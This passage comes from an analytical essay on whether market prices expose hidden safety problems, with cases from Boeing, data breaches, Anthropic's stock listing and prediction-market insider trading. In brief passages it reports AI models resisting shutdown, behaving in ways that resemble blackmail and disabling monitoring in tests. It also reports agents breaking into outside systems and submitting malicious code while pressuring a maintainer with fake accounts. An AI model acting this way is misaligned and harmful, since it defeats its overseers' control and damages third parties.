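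A risk can therefore be far too high for the people on board and still be too small to matter much to shareholders.

### A secret ingredient

In 1954, Armen Alchian, an economist at the research organization RAND, seems to have used share prices to work out the secret fuel in the new hydrogen bomb. A colleague who knew what it was would not tell him, so Alchian listed companies that produced the likely materials, including beryllium, thorium, thallium and lithium, and looked up their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's had soared. He circulated a paper about it, but RAND's management told him to withdraw it, and the paper is now lost.

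In *The stock market speaks*, Newhard (2014) repeated Alchian's exercise with share prices from old newspapers. Alchian's paper was probably about Castle Bravo, the test on 1 March 1954 of the first American hydrogen bomb to use solid lithium fuel. Lithium Corporation shares rose 48%, from $8.875 on the last trading day before the test to $13.125 on 23 March. They ended March up 28%, while the Dow Jones index gained 2.3%. That month, a thorium producer's shares rose by about 20% and the main thallium producer's by about 15%, while a beryllium producer's fell by about 5%.

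Unlike Thiokol's shares, Lithium Corporation's also rose before the event. They gained 73% in the two months before the test, from $5.125 at the end of 1953. Newhard considers this consistent with a leak of inside information, and notes that the American courts had not yet clamped down on insider trading.

But investors could already have learned a good deal from the press. In 1952 *Popular Science* had called lithium "the H Bomb metal" and speculated that bombs might contain it. On 28 January 1954, a month before the test, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that lithium was the key to a new, top-secret hydrogen bomb that was cheaper and easier to transport, and it named Lithium Corporation as a producer. The company's ordinary business was also growing fast. In the first nine months of 1953, the company earned nearly seven times as much as in the same period a year earlier.

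Newhard argues that no commercial news was sudden enough to account for the rise on its own. The shares gained 49% in January, and the *Wall Street Journal* article appeared only at the end of that month, so a leak could also have contributed. According to newspaper prices, the shares ended December at $5.125 and reached $13 only after the successful test. Alchian instead recalled the price climbing from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before the test, which would have been much stronger evidence of a leak.

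Alchian also knew that the secret existed and could list the possible answers. Traders on the day of the Challenger explosion were in a similar position, since they knew about the disaster and had four main suspects. A member of the public worried about AI would lack this advantage, because outsiders don't know to ask about a hidden safety concern before it comes out.

### Boeing between two crashes

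A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. After the first crash, investigators pointed to MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. A faulty sensor had repeatedly activated it.

People at Boeing knew the danger remained. In November 2018, according to the legal blog Cooley PubCo (2022), an internal Safety Review Board found that pilots would have a heavy workload and limited time to react if MCAS kept activating by mistake. The American markets regulator, the SEC (2022), charged that Boeing and its chief executive knew after the first crash that MCAS was an ongoing safety issue, yet reassured the public. Boeing paid $200 million to settle the charges.

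Some employees had been uneasy for longer. *Internal Boeing messages say 737 Max was ‘designed by clowns’* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) quotes a 2016 message in which a company pilot said that clowns had designed the plane and monkeys supervised them. *Designed by clowns* (Shepardson, 2020) reports that in February 2018, eight months before the first crash, one employee asked another whether they would put their family on a MAX. Boeing published these messages only in January 2020. They show real alarm, but much of it was about the flight simulators used for training (Johnsson and Beene, 2020, *Designed by clowns…supervised by monkeys*). The Safety Review Board's finding is better evidence that Boeing knew about the flaw involved in the crashes.

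Investors could not have guessed any of this from the share price. It fell by 6.6% at the time of the Lion Air crash, according to IG's *Boeing's shares plunge 9% after Ethiopian Airlines' plane crash*, and then more than recovered. It reached a record high of $446.01 on 1 March 2019, nine days before the second crash, according to Schaeffer's Research's *Boeing Stock Retreats from Call-Heavy Strike After 737 Crash* (2019). The shares had gained more than 30% since the start of the year, which IG attributes to hopes for trade talks between the United States and China and to Boeing's first year with $100 billion in sales.

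China, Indonesia and Ethiopian Airlines had grounded the plane by the Monday morning after the second crash, Schaeffer's Research reported. Boeing's shares fell 5.3% that day, according to The Columbian. The European Union and India also suspended flights, and over two days the shares fell the most in almost a decade (Jasper and Johnsson, 2019). Boeing's shares have also reacted to less serious accidents once they became public. Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025) studied eight incidents involving Boeing aircraft in the first half of 2024 and found that the company's shares fell significantly around those dates, while shares in its rivals Airbus and Embraer rose.

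An analyst working backwards from the Ethiopian Airlines crash could also easily mistake an earlier fall in Boeing's share price for a sign that safety concerns had leaked. The shares fell on five consecutive days between their record high and the last close before the crash, losing 5.3%, as much as they lost on the first trading day after it. No evidence links the earlier fall to worries about MCAS, and nobody could have known that a plane would crash that Sunday.

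Boeing's size probably mattered too. IG's figures imply that the company was worth nearly $240 billion, so an employee who sold $100,000 of shares was selling less than one two-millionth of it. Even someone who had read the Safety Review Board's finding might have hesitated to bet on it, because Boeing could have corrected the software before another accident, and good news about trade could have pushed the shares up in the meantime.

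### Trading before data breaches and frauds

Investors sometimes trade on bad news before it becomes public. The best evidence comes from data breaches, which hackers and some employees can know about for weeks or months before the company announces them.

In *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches*, Mitts and Talley (2019) looked for bets against such companies in the market for put options. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a share trades at $50 and an option to sell it at $50 costs $2. If the share falls to $44, the option is worth $6 and its owner has tripled their money. If the share stays at $50 or above, the owner loses the $2.

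The researchers began with 4,580 breaches from 2010 to 2015, mostly at private companies, nonprofits and government bodies. Only 145 involved listed companies. They removed companies whose options rarely traded or that had too few similar firms in their industry, which left about 50 breaches. They compared each breached company with others in the same industry that were similar in size, income and debt.

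In the two months before an announcement, the breached companies had more put options outstanding, by 0.36 to 0.75 on a logarithmic scale, and more trading in those options, by 0.53 to 1.28. Mitts and Talley describe the larger effects as increases of about 15% and 79%, but they calculated these percentages by dividing one logarithm by another. On the usual reading, a difference of 0.7 means about twice as many options outstanding, and a difference of 1.28 means about 3.6 times as much trading.

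Investors might always have bet more often against the companies that were breached, so the study also compared each company with its own past. Relative to similar companies, the number of outstanding options rose by about 30 to 38% in the eight months before the announcement, and trading rose by about 26 to 43%. These results are less convincing than they sound because the difference in trading seems to come from a decline at the comparison companies, with no clear increase at the breached ones. Mitts and Talley also acknowledge that the number of outstanding options in the two groups may have begun to diverge before those eight months.

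*Informed Trading Surrounding Data Breaches in Options Markets* (Piccotti and Wang, 2019) also found unusual trading in put options, beginning about three months and about nine months before breach announcements. These studies can't identify who was trading. Mitts and Talley suspect hackers and the people they tip off, but say that employees or managers could have produced the same pattern.

Some insiders did trade. Mondaq summarizes a study of 258 breaches announced between 2011 and 2016, which found that insiders who made opportunistic rather than routine share sales before an announcement avoided significant losses. *Two Recent Cases Highlight the Insider Trading Risks Associated with Cyber Breaches*, by Gesser, Windels and colleagues, describes a former manager at the credit bureau Equifax who settled insider-trading charges.

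The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine doubts that such trading is very profitable, because breaches usually aren't terrible news for a company. A bigger problem for early warning is that the researchers, as in other event studies, already knew which companies and dates to examine, and averaged over dozens of cases.

In a 2016 case, the traders issued the warning themselves. MedSec, a small cybersecurity firm, believed it had found a serious flaw in pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical and took the information to Muddy Waters, a hedge fund known for short selling. Muddy Waters sold the shares short, then published the claim, and the price fell by about 8%. The bet funded the disclosure, but the public learned about the pacemakers from the publication rather than from the share price. Mitts and Talley worry that profits like these could encourage people to break into systems, and that publishing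 a weakness can show less skilled attackers where to attack.

Short sellers also seem to be good at spotting companies that falsify their accounts. *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (Karpoff and Lou, 2010) found that abnormal short interest, the part that a company's ordinary characteristics do not explain, rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and rose most when the misconduct was severe. Companies that attracted more short selling were also found out sooner, and their share prices were less inflated in the meantime.

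This is the most encouraging result for people who hope that trading will expose hidden problems, because 19 months is long enough to act. However, the short sellers may have been choosing companies that were about to be caught anyway, in which case their trades did nothing to speed up discovery. They may also have been outsiders who studied published accounts. Outsiders can find signs of false accounting in public documents, such as profits that never turn into cash, but they can't find an engineer's unpublished test results there.

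### Which secrets reach a price

The formula for an expected fall helps explain why the evidence differs so much. A trader who knows about a data breach is betting on something that has already happened. State laws often require companies to notify the people affected, so the news will probably come out within months. False accounts also already exist, but nobody knows when they will be exposed. Muddy Waters faced even less uncertainty, because it could choose the day of publication.

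Thiokol's engineers knew the O-rings were weak, but shareholders stood to lose much only if a shuttle exploded, and every earlier flight had returned safely. Boeing's staff could likewise hope that no second plane would crash before the company fixed MCAS. In both cases, betting against the shares meant betting on an accident that might never happen.

It also mattered how much of a company's value depended on the secret. Newhard left Westinghouse, Monsanto and DuPont out of the comparison because bomb materials were too small a part of their business to move their share prices. Lithium Corporation was a small company with one main product, so its shares were a fairly direct bet on lithium.

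Hackers and hedge funds also have no job at the company to lose, whereas many of the best-informed people at Thiokol and Boeing were employees. Being employees may have done as much to keep them from trading as the size of the expected profit did, and it is impossible to tell from these cases how much each mattered.

The sample of cases is also biased, because researchers chose them after learning that something had gone wrong. Nobody has a comparable list of cases in which employees' worries led to trading but nothing went wrong, so nobody can tell how often a suspicious fall in a share price would have been a false alarm.

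An engineer who has seen a model disable its monitoring in 40 of 1,000 runs knows a fact, as the hackers did. But if the developer can keep that result private, the engineer's bet pays off only if a customer suffers harm or someone else reveals the flaw. The engineer is then in much the same position as the staff at Thiokol. A rule that forced developers to publish such results within, say, three months would make the bet more attractive, but it would also give the public the results directly.

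## Whether a safety concern would move an AI developer's share price

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. In *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, Constantin (2026) calls it the first big "pure-play AI stock", meaning that AI is its whole business. A serious flaw in Claude should therefore affect Anthropic's share price more than a similar flaw would affect the share price of a company that also sells advertising or rockets.

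SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, listed its shares in June, but its established rocket business makes it hard to compare with Anthropic (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). Google's parent Alphabet and Facebook's parent Meta have been listed for years. OpenAI had not listed by 6 December. It announced in June that it had filed confidentially for an IPO (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), and its finance chief told staff in August that it would go public in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

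An engineer at OpenAI would therefore have to bet against another company whose business depends on OpenAI. The share prices of such companies do react to news about OpenAI. On 4 December, investors learned that its annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest level in more than three years, and those of the chipmakers AMD and Broadcom also fell sharply, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). But these companies sell computing power and chips, so they lose sales if OpenAI buys less. A safety flaw that left OpenAI's spending unchanged would barely affect them.

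Shares in a large parent company are also a poor way to bet on one model. Suppose AI models make up 10% of a parent's value, and an incident would destroy 15% of that, or 1.5% of the parent's total value. If a hidden safety concern raises the yearly chance of the incident from 2% to 10%, the parent's shares should fall by only 0.12%. It can even be unclear whether the shares would rise or fall. Constantin reports that Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the buyers of $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing. A flaw in Claude would hurt Alphabet as a shareholder in Anthropic but might help it as a competitor.

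### How large the fall should be

The engineer's concern is more likely to move the share price of a developer with no other business. Suppose again that the concern raises the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 10%, and that an incident would now cost 15% of the whole company's value, which is more than Morton Thiokol lost on the day of the Challenger explosion. If investors knew what the engineer knows, the share price should fall by 8% × 15% = 1.2%, by the same calculation as for Thiokol.

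A 1.2% fall would take more than $14 billion off the value of Anthropic's outstanding shares, which were worth about $1.2 trillion on 20 November, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). But if the share price typically moves by 4% a day, the fall is less than a third of an ordinary day's movement. A fall would normally have to be about 8% to count as unusual in an event study. To justify a fall that large, the concern would have to raise the chance of an incident from 2% to about 55%.

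If an AI developer's share price swings by 4% a day, an analyst would have to average the price changes after about 45 similar concerns to distinguish a fall of 1.2% from chance, and nobody has that many cases from one developer.

The engineer's own bet would be unattractive too. Selling $100,000 of shares short would earn $1,200 on average, before the cost of borrowing them. Over the 30 trading days before release, ordinary price movements of 4% a day would typically produce a gain or loss of about $22,000.

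Some assumptions in this example could be too cautious. If an incident would halve the company's value, the justified fall in its share price would be 4%. If instead the flaw would go uncorrected for five years, the justified fall would be nearly 6%, up from the original 1.2%. A suppressed warning might also suggest that managers were hiding other problems, which could matter more to investors than the flaw itself.

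However, Anthropic's shares have so far been much more volatile than the example assumes. They rose 10.98% on 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026), and 15.7% on the next trading day, according to 24/7 Wall St. New listings are often volatile, so these swings may shrink. But investors also disagree about what the company is worth. Constantin reports that the research firm New Constructs valued it at as little as $144 billion in October, while the first trades on 19 November implied a value of more than $2 trillion.

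### Harm to other people

The calculation includes only shareholders' losses from an incident. If a model caused $50 billion of damage to hospitals and power companies, and its developer paid a tenth of that, the $5 billion would be about 0.4% of the value of a $1.2 trillion company. A flaw that raised the chance of this incident by eight percentage points would add $4 billion to the public's expected losses but should lower the share price by only about 0.03%.

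Fines add little to what shareholders could lose over a safety concern. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the EU's AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Reuters put Anthropic's valuation at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months. At that ratio, the maximum fine would cost shareholders less than 0.1% of the company's value, even if they were certain that the Commission would impose it. An investigation could cost more if it restricted sales in Europe or frightened customers away.

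Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than their shares are worth, and the share price can't reflect the full damage from the worst incidents. Shareholders in a $1.2 trillion company would lose everything they held in it whether an incident left the company owing $2 trillion or $20 trillion. Insurance may not cover the rest. In the prospectus it had to publish before selling shares, Anthropic warned that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

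Some dangerous discoveries could even raise the share price. A model that breaks out of its test environment has shown that it can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and customers may pay for that skill. If the news persuaded investors that the model's abilities added 2% to the developer's value, it would more than offset the 1.2% fall in the example. This may be a particular problem at Anthropic. Its core business plan is for AI to improve AI, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Evidence that Claude could do research with little supervision would therefore encourage investors, even though the same ability might worry a safety engineer.

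The share price can also fall because a company acts responsibly. Suppose that releasing a flawed model would reduce the developer's value by 1.2%, while postponing the release to fix the flaw would reduce it by 3% because of lost sales. The price would then fall further if investors learned that the company had chosen to wait than if it had gone ahead. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as promising at the listing to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. If the company keeps that promise, a sharp fall in its shares may mean that it has dealt with a problem the public no longer needs to fear.

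### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic has already told investors a great deal about what could go wrong. The risk section of its prospectus is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The most quoted sentence says that "[c]oncerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

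The sentence reveals that some of Anthropic's staff are worried, but not who they are, which model worries them or which test results prompted their concern. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks Anthropic is downplaying the danger.

Other passages are more concrete. DMNews quotes an admission that Anthropic's models have shown "behavior resembling blackmail" and tried to resist shutdown in testing. Nolan reports a warning that because the models write much of the company's code and increasingly do its safety research, misaligned behavior could undermine that work. Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well they are aligned.

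An investor who has read all of this still doesn't know about the engineer's test results. Bayes' rule shows why a general warning reveals so little. Suppose 99% of developers with a serious hidden flaw would include the warning, and 98% of those without one would too. Reading the warning would then multiply the odds of a flaw by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. A leaked test report that was 20 times as likely to exist if the flaw was real would multiply the odds by 20.

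The State of AI argues that the prospectus deserves more weight than Anthropic's earlier public warnings, because the company is legally liable for what it tells investors about risks. That liability is a good reason to believe the concerns are sincere. But it also encourages lawyers to include every risk they can think of, making it harder for investors to tell which ones seriously worry the engineers.

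Resignations can reveal more than legal boilerplate, although any test results may stay hidden, as with David Robinson's essay on leaving OpenAI. According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), an Anthropic researcher quit in September and warned that leading developers were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Investors could take these strong opinions from well-informed people into account when Anthropic sold its shares.

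Investors bought $81 billion of the shares anyway, at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 that Anthropic had proposed. They may have dismissed the warnings, or they may have been willing to pay even more without them, and the offer price is consistent with both explanations.

### Prices after public safety news

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic also said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Share price changes after such incidents could show how investors respond once a concern is public, but neither company had a share price for most of 2026.

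OpenAI's shareholders include listed companies such as Microsoft, but their share prices are a poor measure of the damage. CBS News reported that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion. If the break-in had reduced that by 5%, a $3 trillion company that owned a quarter of OpenAI would have lost less than 0.4% of its own value. OpenAI's managers evidently thought a stock market listing was still possible, since the finance chief's remarks to staff about one came only a month later.

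In October, the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic was still private, but people were betting on its value in prediction markets. Mowshowitz estimates from those markets that the company's value fell by about 4% that month on disappointing revenue figures. The price change in the hours after the Institute's disclosure, before other news arrived, would be more useful for judging the disclosure's effect. Anthropic's successful share sale in November shows only that the disclosure didn't drive investors away.

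The next test came just before Anthropic's listing. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by building AI without safeguards. Two days later, a group of scientists published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic set its $83 offer price that day, and the shares opened 34% above it the next morning. The California suit could have raised or lowered demand for the shares, because investors might expect Anthropic to win customers from OpenAI or to face similar claims. The scientists' statement should have had a clearer effect, but any reduction in demand was too small to see.

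A fall in the whole market could easily have been mistaken for a delayed reaction in Anthropic's shares, which closed on their first day 13% below their opening price and fell again the next day. *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink* (Venema, 2026) describes a broad sell-off that Friday. Investors were also nervous about a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive had resigned the previous week, and about the amount of money going into data centers.

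The effect of the European news in December was even harder to separate from that of other news. On Friday 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. According to Stanciuc, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its questions. The Nasdaq index fell by 2.37% that day, and Xinhua reports that investors were also weighing OpenAI's weak revenue and an unexpected fall in American employment. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) explains that Nasdaq had announced the night before that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 index. Funds that track the index would have to buy Anthropic's shares.

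If Anthropic's shares normally moved in line with the Nasdaq, the general fall alone would have lowered their price by 2.37%, more than 30 times the effect of the maximum European fine. But Anthropic had traded on only eleven days, too few to estimate how its shares moved with the index. The alternative test described earlier, which ranks a day's abnormal return against previous ones, would also fail, because even if 4 December had been the worst of the eleven days, one day in eleven is about 9%, above the usual 5% threshold.

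Investors respond quickly to some kinds of bad news about a company. Nvidia's shares fell by 7.81% on 4 December after the news site Semafor reported that it would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. Some of that fall came from the wider sell-off, but Nvidia fell more than three times as much as the Nasdaq. A missed deadline is a specific, dated fact that any investor can check. A hidden safety concern would be more likely to produce such a reaction if the test logs were published with it.

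### When nobody could collect

A bet against Anthropic's shares, like a contract on an AI catastrophe, is worthless if nobody survives to collect. Moving the money into government bonds or supermarket shares would not help, since these would be worthless too. Even if investors took the danger of human extinction seriously, they would have little reason to mark down Anthropic's shares more than other companies', so there might be no abnormal return to detect.

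Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, therefore suggested looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save. People who expect AI to make them much richer also have less reason to save, because they will have plenty to spend later. In either case, borrowers must offer more interest to attract lenders. A standard formula captures both effects:

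*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, *g* is 2% and nobody expects extinction, the real rate is 3%. A 3% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 6%. Growth of 5% a year with no risk of extinction would produce the same rate.

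Low real interest rates suggest that investors expect neither disaster nor prosperity, while high rates could mean they expect either. Real rates were low when the essay appeared, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. They found that real rates tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth. Their evidence about extinction was weaker and came partly from research that linked fear of nuclear war or an early death to lower saving.

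Their argument also implies that someone who thinks the market is ignoring the danger could profit before a catastrophe by betting against long-term bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise. The bet pays off in time to spend the money if other investors become frightened five years before the catastrophe, but it is almost useless if they notice only in the final week. The trader must also persuade lenders to keep financing the position while the rest of the market disagrees. A few worried engineers, even wealthy ones, would have little influence on a bond market worth tens of trillions of dollars.

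*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined how bond yields, the returns investors earn by holding bonds, moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen. On average they fell, especially on long-term bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the model above, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or to think extreme outcomes less likely.

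The fall in bond yields might mean the new models reassured people, or disappointed them. But the formula treats everyone as a single average saver. If a new model makes office workers fear for their jobs, they may save more as a precaution, which would lower interest rates even if AI had become more dangerous. Bond yields also respond to central banks, government borrowing and other economic news, so a fall that lasts for weeks is hard to attribute to a single release.

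Another problem is that frightened investors tend to buy government bonds. On 4 December, as AI shares fell, the yield on ten-year American government bonds dropped from 5.08% to 5.02%, which Xinhua attributes to investors seeking safety. An AI scare can therefore push yields down if investors expect to survive it, but should push them up if they don't.

Interest rates would be an even weaker signal of a flaw in one model. Suppose the engineer's discovery meant a one-time 0.1% chance of human extinction, or about eight million expected deaths at today's population, and every investor learned of it and believed it. Spread over ten years, that risk would add about 0.01 percentage points to the yield on a ten-year bond. The yield moved six times as much on 4 December.

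## What trades by insiders have revealed on prediction markets

Some people with inside knowledge of AI companies seem to have traded on it using event contracts, which are much narrower bets than shares or bonds. The publicly reported trades concerned launch dates, search rankings and a chief executive's return to his job, and none concerned a safety problem.

### Bets on OpenAI's plans

Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the Wired report, the executive Fidji Simo told staff about the firing in an internal message and gave Polymarket as an example of the markets involved. OpenAI hasn't named the employee or described the trades, so outsiders can't tell what the trades might have revealed.

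Polymarket's trades are recorded on a public blockchain, which identifies traders by digital wallet address instead of name. The financial data company Unusual Whales examined bets on OpenAI placed since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades. Its criteria included the account's age, its trading history and the size of the investment. The flagged bets were about the release dates of products such as the video generator Sora, GPT-5 and the ChatGPT browser, and about whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive.

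The browser bets look the most suspicious. In the 40 hours before the launch, 13 wallets that had never traded before bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of about $24,000 each. Matt Saincome, who runs Unusual Whales, calls this clustering "the tell". This evidence would be more convincing with a count of the new wallets that bet on the wrong outcome in the same period. If there were dozens, the 13 could simply be the gamblers who guessed right.

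Other cases involved less money. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never bet from it again. The bettor may have heard something from inside the company or guessed that investors and staff would force the board to back down. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes a handful of accounts that bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000.

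If insiders were behind even some of these bets, they were willing to risk well-paid jobs for a few thousand dollars, or to tip off friends who would trade for them. That is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that company rules may not keep all inside information out of a market. But the browser bets came less than two days before the public learned of the launch. The engineer with six weeks until release would need to trade much earlier to give a useful warning.

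### Bets on Google's search rankings

ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) summarizes the criminal complaint against Michele Spagnuolo, an information security engineer at Google. Prosecutors say that Spagnuolo looked at Google's confidential search data, then bet on the company's annual list of top searches through a Polymarket account called AlphaRaccoon. One bet, placed when Polymarket's price implied a chance close to zero, was that the singer d4vd would be the most-searched person of 2025. Google published the list on 4 December 2025, and prosecutors say the account made a profit of $1.2 million on its bets about the list.

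The near-zero price made the bet lucrative and shows how little the public had learned before the account started buying. Like Kyle's insider, a trader who is certain of the outcome wants the price to stay wrong until they finish buying. Traders who noticed AlphaRaccoon's orders might have inferred that somebody knew the answer, but everyone else learned it from Google.

Google said the employee had found the material with a tool available to all its staff. Many people could therefore have known the ranking, which would be published on a predictable date and clearly show who had won. A launch date has much the same advantages for an insider once the company has settled on it. A hidden safety concern is usually known to fewer people, has no predictable publication date, and is harder to turn into a bet with an indisputable outcome.

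The absence of safety trades is only weak evidence that safety engineers would refuse to bet. Polymarket has offered many contracts on release dates but very few on what goes wrong in a developer's tests, so an engineer who wanted to trade on a flaw would have struggled to find a suitable contract.

### The few accounts that move prices

Individual cases can't show how common informed trading is. Gómez-Cram and co-authors (2026) tried to measure it across all of Polymarket, using 1.72 million accounts, 210,322 markets and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their method. They kept the events, contracts, sizes, prices and timing of each account's trades but randomized whether it had bought or sold, flipping all its trades on the same event together. They repeated this 10,000 times and checked how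 often the randomized trades did as well as the real ones.

Gómez-Cram and co-authors called an account a skilled winner if fewer than 5% of the random versions did as well. About 54,000 accounts, or 3.14% of the total, passed. Their orders predicted both the next price movement and the final outcome, so the researchers credit this small group with most of the platform's price discovery.

The 3.14% figure is weak evidence of skill on its own, because with a 5% threshold up to one account in twenty can look skilled by luck. A second test, in which the researchers split the events at random into two sets, is more persuasive. Of the accounts that looked skilled in the first set, 44% also looked skilled in the second. If the first result had been luck, only about 5% should have done so. Nechepurenko notes that the comparable figure for managers of share funds is roughly 10%.

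These results fit the earlier finding by Bossaerts and colleagues about the influence of a few good traders, but they don't show that the skilled winners were insiders. The test can't detect an insider who bets on only one event, because half of the random versions leave the trade unchanged and so do just as well. Even a trader who wins equal bets on four separate events would be matched by 1 in 16 random versions (6.25%), which is still too many to pass. The owner of the wallet that bet on Altman's return could not have passed this test, however good their information was.

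In a separate search for one-time traders, Gómez-Cram and co-authors flagged 1,950 accounts as suspected insiders. Each account had been opened recently, used for a single event and then abandoned, and had traded and earned more than set amounts. Three had bet on the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The leading account's profit matched, to the dollar, the figure in the indictment of Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier whom prosecutors accuse of trading on classified plans, so the search can find an account that investigators also suspect. But nobody has measured how many of the 1,947 accounts besides those three belonged to people who were merely lucky.

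Mitts and Ofir (2026) cast a wider net. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, reports that they screened 93,000 markets and 50,000 wallets, and flagged 210,718 pairs of a wallet and a market in which the trading looked informed. They scored each pair on five things:

- how large the bet was compared with other people's bets
- how large it was compared with the same trader's other bets
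- how profitable it was
- how soon before the event the trader placed it
- how consistently the trader bet in one direction

The flagged pairs made about $143 million in total, an average of only about $680 each. Because the screen used profit as a criterion, it was bound to flag some lucky winners. The $143 million is the profit on trades that resemble insider trading, and an unknown part of it came from luck or skill.

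### Skill, luck and inside knowledge

Suppose 10,000 people each open an account, place one large bet on a different contract priced at 10 cents, and never return. If the prices are fair, about 1,000 of them will win ten times their stake. Suppose 50 insiders do the same and all win. An investigator who searches for new accounts that made one large, profitable bet will find about 1,050, and fewer than one in twenty will belong to an insider.

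Repeated success helps to rule out luck, but it doesn't show whether a trader relied on skill or secret information. As Nechepurenko points out, a trader who is good at pricing bets on basketball players looks the same in Gómez-Cram's test as one who trades on classified information. Someone who studies AI companies closely might predict several launches from job advertisements, website changes and hints from staff. To prove that a trader used a secret, an investigator has to show that the trader had access to it, and can't do so from trading records.

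If the market price accurately reflects a safety concern, whether the trader was an insider or a clever outsider may not matter much to the public. The trader's identity matters a great deal if people treat the trade itself as the warning, because a developer could dismiss the trade as the work of gamblers.

### How much leaked before the news

Another approach ignores the traders and looks at the price. Nechepurenko calculates a leakage score, which measures how much of a contract's total price change happened before the public learned the news:

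leakage score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final price − opening price)

If a contract opens at 20 cents, trades at 60 cents just before the news and then pays $1, the score is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5. This means that the price already reflected half of the information by then. A score of zero means that the price reflected none of it, and a negative score means that the price first moved in the wrong direction.

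The method worked for very few markets. Nechepurenko started with 12,708 contracts on military action, regulatory decisions and company announcements, where insiders seemed most likely to have an advantage, but could compute a score for only 88. A contract with a deadline can be scored only if it pays out, because otherwise there is no event to date. The event also needs a clear time, and when a sample of events was dated a second time, the exact day matched the first attempt in only 57.8% of cases. When Nechepurenko measured the price at slightly different times before the news, just 12 of the 88 scores stayed reasonably stable.

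Coverage was no better for cases that had already raised suspicions. Of 32 contracts from eight publicly documented episodes, only one could be scored, on whether American regulators would approve Bitcoin funds. Its score was 0.012, meaning that only about 1% of the price change came early. Fourteen others could not be scored because their wording was too vague, with terms such as "strike" and "custody".

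Most of the scores that could be computed were negative, meaning that prices had moved the wrong way before the news. This is partly because a contract on whether something will happen by a deadline loses value each day that it doesn't happen. If the event then occurs late, the price will have fallen before the news even if nobody traded on false information. When Nechepurenko corrected for this, the typical score for formal regulatory decisions since 2024 rose from −0.21 to about zero. The score for less formal regulatory announcements stayed well below zero, so something else was also pushing those prices the wrong way.

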